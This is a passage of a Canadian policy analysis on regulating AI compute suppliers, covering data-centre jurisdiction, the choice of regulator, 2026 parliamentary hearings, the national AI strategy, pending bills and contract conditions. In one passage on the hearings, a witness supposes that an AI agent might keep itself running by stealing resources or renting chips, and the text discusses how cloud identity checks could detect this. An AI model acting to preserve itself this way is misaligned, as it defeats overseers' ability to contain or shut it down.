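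Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu (2025), in *AI Compute Sovereignty*, separate three kinds of control that people often confuse: where the machines are, which country's company owns them, and which country's company supplied the chips. They checked where nine of the largest cloud providers offered AI chips. American companies ran 87 of the 132 locations, Chinese companies 39 and European companies six. The count doesn't account for the size of each location, and it leaves out Bell and Telus because none of the nine providers was Canadian. Epoch AI's estimates measure quantity better, and they put the combined share of all countries other than the United States and China at about 18% of the compute sold since 2022.

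*Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (Government of Canada, 2026) describes the AI data centres and cloud services available in Canada as "largely foreign-owned and controlled". But location matters more than ownership for a regulator, because Canadian law applies to a machine in Montreal whether Bell or Amazon owns it, just as Canadian safety law applies to a foreign-owned factory.

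| Machines | Provider | What a Canadian statute could do |
|---|---|---|
| In Canada | Canadian | Apply every duty, with inspections and court orders |
| In Canada | Foreign | The same, though the provider's home country may make demands of its own |
| Abroad | Canadian | Require reports from the company, unless local law forbids them |
| Abroad | Foreign, with a Canadian customer | Require the customer to report its own use |
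| Abroad | Foreign, with a foreign customer | Almost nothing |

The fourth row matters most for Canadian developers. If Cohere rents chips in Ohio, Canada can require Cohere to report the training but would have trouble requiring the data centre to confirm it. The regulator would have only the developer's own report, which supplier duties were supposed to supplement. An agreement to exchange reports with the United States would fix this, but the United States does not generally require providers to report on their customers, so it has few reports to exchange.

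Parliament can apply its laws to foreign companies with a real and substantial connection to Canada. In December 2024, a British Columbia court upheld a privacy order against Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company that had collected photographs of people in the province but had no office there. A foreign cloud company that sells to Canadians has a comparable connection. But enforcing an order against a company with no money, staff or machines in Canada is harder than winning the case.

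The second row has a complication too, because American law can require an American company to hand over data it controls, even if the data are in Canada. An American provider could therefore have to give the US government a Canadian customer's ownership records. This is another reason to have customers file those records directly with the regulator.

Canada could not easily solve the problem by making developers use domestic data centres. Its trade agreement with the United States and Mexico, in force since 2020, bars it from requiring a business to use or locate computing facilities in Canada as a condition of operating there. The agreement's digital trade chapter does not cover government purchasing, so Ottawa can still require that its own data be kept at Canadian sites. A duty to register machines already in Canada does not raise this difficulty, provided it treats Canadian and foreign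 companies alike.

Canada's export rules add little. Canada requires permits to export listed goods, and a general item on its list covers goods of American origin, to stop people from using Canada to get around American embargoes. Chips made in Taiwan may not count as American goods under that item, although American export rules generally still apply to them. Using a machine in Quebec from abroad over the internet also does not normally count as exporting it. The permit system would therefore cover somebody who shipped a thousand GPUs out of Halifax but not somebody in Shanghai who rented them, so Canada depends on the new American rule on remote access for such rentals.

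### Choosing a regulator

Under AIDA's 2022 text, the minister would have chosen a senior official from the industry department, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, as AI and Data Commissioner. AIGS Canada objected that the department promotes the industry. That objection is stronger now because the department also recruits data centre projects. In *Enabling large-scale sovereign AI data centres*, it invited proposals for sites of more than 100 megawatts. An official who had spent a year persuading a company to build in Canada would have a conflict of interest when deciding whether to fine it for failing to identify a customer.

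AIGS Canada preferred an independent commission like the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission, but that commission's history shows how limited independence can be. In late 2007 it insisted on safety upgrades before a reactor that made medical isotopes could restart. Parliament passed a special law to restart the reactor, and in January 2008 cabinet removed Linda Keen as the commission's president. A court upheld the removal because the commission's members had secure terms but its president served at cabinet's pleasure. A law meant to create an independent regulator should therefore give its head a secure term as well as its members.

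The nuclear model is also too large for supplier reports alone. Few Canadian companies would have to report, so a commission of the size AIGS Canada wanted would make sense only if it also regulated developers. A team of perhaps ten engineers and accountants inside an existing agency would be enough to handle the supplier reports.

The government may soon have such an agency. Two bills from June 2026 would put online safety and private-sector privacy under a single Digital Safety and Data Protection Commission, according to Hicks Morley's *Canada Tables Bill C-36, the Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act* (2026). The commission could issue binding orders and penalties of up to $10 million or 3% of global revenue, with higher fines for the worst offences. The AI minister, Evan Solomon, promised a regulator "with teeth" at a conference in September (Nichols, *AI minister affirms Canada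 will have tech super-regulator “with teeth”*, 2026).

The commission's design has drawn criticism that would apply equally to supplier duties. Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, objects that the commission would not be bound by the rules of evidence, could hold secret hearings and could decide cases with a single member appointed by cabinet, according to JURIST's *Canada bill would shift private-sector privacy enforcement to new data regulator* (2026). The digital rights group OpenMedia also asked for more independence, in testimony described in Schuler's *OpenMedia to CHPC*. Some secrecy is justified when a hearing concerns a developer's unreleased model. But a single political appointee should not be able to disconnect a company in a closed hearing, which is a reason to leave long cut-offs to a court.

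A commission that mainly handles children's accounts and privacy complaints may also have nobody who can tell whether a provider's reported chip-hours are plausible. The Canadian AI Safety Institute, a federal body that researches AI risks, has relevant expertise, and the national strategy gives it $50 million for work that includes evaluating models. It has no power to issue orders, but the commission would, so a statute could let the commission share reports with the institute under the same confidentiality rules.

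| Regulator | In its favour | Against it |
|---|---|---|
| Commissioner in the industry department | Quick to set up, close to technical staff | The department also promotes and recruits data centres |
| Digital Safety and Data Protection Commission | Would already have powers to order and fine | Not yet created, little knowledge of computing hardware |
| New AI commission | Expertise and, with secure terms, independence | Expensive unless it also regulates developers |

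The second option is best for a law limited to reporting, if Parliament creates the commission and sets the appointment rules. A broader AI act that licensed developers would justify a body of its own.

### The 2026 hearings

The House of Commons industry committee, which had studied AIDA, began a new study of AI on 9 March 2026. Wyatt Tessari L'Allié of AIGS Canada was one of the first witnesses. His organisation had asked for customer checks and capacity reports in 2023, but he now focused more on AI agents. He told the committee that governments had "little to no visibility" into how many agents were running or what they were doing, and that Ottawa should urgently work with AI companies, data centres and internet service providers to find out (Standing Committee on Industry and Technology's *Evidence, Number 027* (2026)). He also asked for a moratorium on the newest agents and for plans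 to contain and shut down agents that malfunction.

One of his reasons, that an agent might keep itself running by stealing resources or renting a service, bears directly on cloud providers. An agent that rents chips needs an account and a way to pay, so a provider that checks its customers' identities has a good chance of noticing when no real person or company is behind an order for a large cluster. It is much less likely to notice an order for a handful of chips, because no sensible threshold for identity checks would cover a customer that small.

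The wider request is much harder to meet because neither data centre operators nor cloud providers can reliably count agents from their records. An internet provider could collect more by inspecting its customers' traffic, but that information is close to the kind the Supreme Court protected in *Spencer* and *Bykovets*. Ottawa could get useful data more cheaply from the companies that run popular models, since they can see when a customer uses a model as an agent. It would not see agents built on open models, except those that providers reported after a confirmed attack.

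The committee also heard about Canada's dependence on others' computing infrastructure. Dugan O'Neil, vice-president of research at Simon Fraser University, testified on the same day that compute was becoming "as strategically important as energy infrastructure" and that Canada critically needed sovereign infrastructure. He wanted Canadian researchers and companies to have access to supercomputers. His university was working with Bell and the server maker Hypertec on such projects, so it had an interest in the outcome, but he may still be right about the shortage.

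David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto who once led a team testing Anthropic's models, agreed with Tessari L'Allié about the security risks. But he spent most of his time on the concern that AI could leave most people without economic bargaining power. Supplier duties in one country would not address that problem, and Duvenaud argued that only global coordination could.

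The cloud company Oracle sent a witness to the Standing Committee on Industry and Technology on 7 May (*Evidence, Number 038* (2026)), and Solomon appeared on 15 June. The committee held its last meeting on the subject the next day. Writing for the disarmament group Mines Action Canada, Giuliani expected the committee's report after the House returned in the autumn. The Senate gave one of its committees until 31 December 2026 to submit a final report on AI (Senate of Canada).

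### Owning compute and regulating it

The national AI strategy, released on 4 June 2026, addresses O'Neil's concern at length. It estimates that Canadian businesses will need 5.5 gigawatts of AI compute by 2030. The strategy promises a public supercomputer, $700 million more to help smaller companies pay for Canadian compute, and partnerships with data centre companies that have proposed 850 megawatts by 2030. But it places no legal duties on companies that supply computing power. Its section on safe infrastructure covers model evaluations, labels for AI-generated content, voluntary certification and cooperation with frontier developers.

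The strategy's argument for owning compute is that infrastructure should not depend on platforms that a foreign government can restrict or withdraw. Eight days after the strategy's release, Canadians lost access to two Anthropic models because of a US Commerce Department order. This illustrated the danger, but a Canadian-owned data centre would not have helped, because Anthropic itself turned off the models. Canadians would have needed a comparable model that they could run themselves. Canadian-owned data centres also run on American-designed chips, and the Commerce Department has just shown that it can attach conditions to those chips.

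The argument for regulating compute concerns what customers do with it, and who owns the hardware has little bearing on that. A Canadian company can rent chips to a reckless developer as easily as an American company can, and a government-owned supercomputer needs customer checks too. Canada can regulate foreign-owned machines on its soil without buying them.

The two aims support each other in some ways. A provider whose staff and assets are all in Canada is less likely to face contradictory orders from two governments, and each new data centre in Canada gives a Canadian regulator more activity to observe. But the aims also conflict, because a government that has put public money into a data centre wants it full of paying customers and may hesitate to impose checks that drive some of them to the United States. The strategy openly welcomes the large foreign cloud companies, which it expects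 to deliver much of the new capacity. A minister who has to meet a target in megawatts will be tempted to delay the checks.

### The bills of late 2026

In early December 2026, no successor to AIDA was before Parliament. Two federal bills touch on AI, but neither targets companies that supply computing power.

Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, would be among the first Canadian laws to put safety duties directly on operators of AI chatbots, according to Osler's *Bill C-34 at a glance*. Bill C-36 would replace the private-sector privacy law. The bill drops the tribunal proposed in Bill C-27, according to Gowling WLG's *Ottawa tables long-awaited federal privacy reform legislation*. The firm writes elsewhere that the bill includes rules on automated decisions but no separate AI statute.

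| Measure | Who has duties | Stage | Company that only rents out chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bill C-34 | Operators of social media, chatbots and other regulated online services | In committee | Probably not covered |
| Bill C-36 | Businesses that handle personal information | Introduced in June, then at second reading | Covered for personal information, with no reports on compute |
| Bill C-8 | Designated operators of vital services | Passed in June | Not covered directly |
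| Saskatchewan's AI bill | People who use AI in certain deceptive or undisclosed ways | Introduced in November | Probably not covered |

*Saskatchewan introduces bill targeting deceptive AI content* (Kervin, 2026) reports that the province calls the bill Canada's first legislative framework for deceptive AI.

Tessari L'Allié called C-34 an important first step but said its effect would depend on the details (paNOW's *Feds' AI bill good 'first step'* (2026)). Many of those details are missing from the bill. *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?* (Geist, 2026) reports that members of Parliament defended leaving dozens of important issues to regulations, and that one claimed a bill settling them all would run to 1,500 pages. Critics also complained that AIDA left too much to regulations. The repeated complaint suggests that a bill on suppliers should set out its main duties in the text to avoid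 the same criticism.

C-34 was still in hearings at the heritage committee on 2 December (Geist, 2026, *Fixing the Safe Social Media Act*), but a member could not add supplier duties to it there. The House's rules do not allow amendments that go beyond the scope of the bill as it stood at second reading, and customer checks for data centres have little to do with social media. A duty on suppliers would therefore need a new bill, or cabinet would have to add cloud services to the schedule in C-8, though C-8 covers cybersecurity, not customer identification.

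The government has focused on other AI issues. In July it opened a consultation on AI transparency, including whether people should know when they are talking to a machine (BNN Bloomberg's *Human or AI bot?* (2026)). In December, Solomon said that Canada urgently needed a global safety board, which Prime Minister Mark Carney has also promoted abroad (Global News' *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board*). An international body could eventually set common thresholds for reporting compute, which would ease the problem of customers who move, but each country would still need to collect the reports.

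### Duties through public money

Ottawa could impose some duties without a statute by writing them into contracts. Governments often attach conditions to funding. Companies that took subsidies under the American CHIPS Act of 2022 had to agree not to expand advanced chipmaking in China for ten years, and the US government could reclaim the money if they did.

The federal government has also used its purchasing to influence companies that the provinces normally regulate. Under the Federal Contractors Program, a company with at least 100 employees in Canada that wins a federal contract worth $1 million or more must commit to employment equity for its whole Canadian workforce, not only the staff working on the contract. A company that breaks the commitment can lose the right to bid. A similar program could require any cloud provider selling to the government to register its Canadian clusters,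 identify its largest customers and report attacks launched from its machines. Because the company agrees to the terms, the constitutional problem is much smaller, provided the contract is a genuine purchase or grant and not disguised regulation.

This is a good time to add a reporting clause to government agreements. The strategy describes its 850 megawatts of partnerships as still being finalised and calls for the government to act as an "anchor customer" for Canadian technology. In May, the Government of Canada (2026) stated that it had not yet committed any money under its call for large data centres. Adding the clause before signing takes very little effort, whereas reopening a signed agreement would give the company a chance to ask for something in return.

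Ottawa can also influence providers by attaching conditions to the subsidies it gives their customers. In December 2024, it promised Cohere up to $240 million to buy computing power at a new Canadian data centre, which CoreWeave was to run. Ottawa could have required Cohere to rent only from a provider that keeps specified records. The same condition could apply to the $700 million for smaller companies, which would give any provider that wanted their business a reason to keep those records.

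The main weakness of contract conditions is that they would cover only part of the market. The planned partnerships amount to about 15% of the compute that the strategy expects businesses to need by 2030. Even if they grew to 2.3 gigawatts, the most that the strategy mentions, they would supply about 42%. A developer that wanted to avoid scrutiny would choose a provider outside the partnerships. Contract conditions also end with the contract, and the usual remedy is to withhold money, which will not deter a company that has already received it. The conditions would not avoid Charter limits either. In *Spencer*, the internet provider's terms of service did not give the police unrestricted access to subscriber information, and a clause in a cloud contract would not necessarily give the government such access to customer information.

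Promises with no money attached are weaker still. On 3 September 2026, 23 companies, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Bell, Telus, Anthropic and Cohere, signed a federal accord on new data centres (Hemmadi, 2026, *AI giants sign federal pledge that Canadian data centres will bring benefits*). Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada's Responsible Data Centre Development Principles* (2026) sets out five commitments, on local benefits, electricity costs, water and the environment, transparency, and strategic value to Canada. None concerns who a data centre's customers are or what AI they build. The accord has no penalties, and critics quoted in CP24's *Why federal guidelines for AI data centres are facing pushback* (2026) saw little to stop companies from ignoring it. According to The Logic, Solomon said most of the issues were provincial or municipal, and that those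 governments could enforce the commitments through approvals or deals with operators.

In one commitment, the companies promised independently verifiable information on the power use of their projects. The drafters probably did not intend it, but a regulator could use those figures to estimate the maximum number of chips at each site. This would be a start on the hardware count that AIGS Canada wanted, though it would not identify customers and would miss companies that did not sign.

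Contracts would be most useful as a trial. If Ottawa required a few subsidised data centres to report chip-hours for two years, it would learn what the reports cost, how many customers exceeded each threshold and whether officials could interpret the results. Parliament had no such evidence when it considered AIDA. The trial should have a fixed end date, because a government that can cite voluntary reports from its partners may feel less pressure to pass a law for everyone else.
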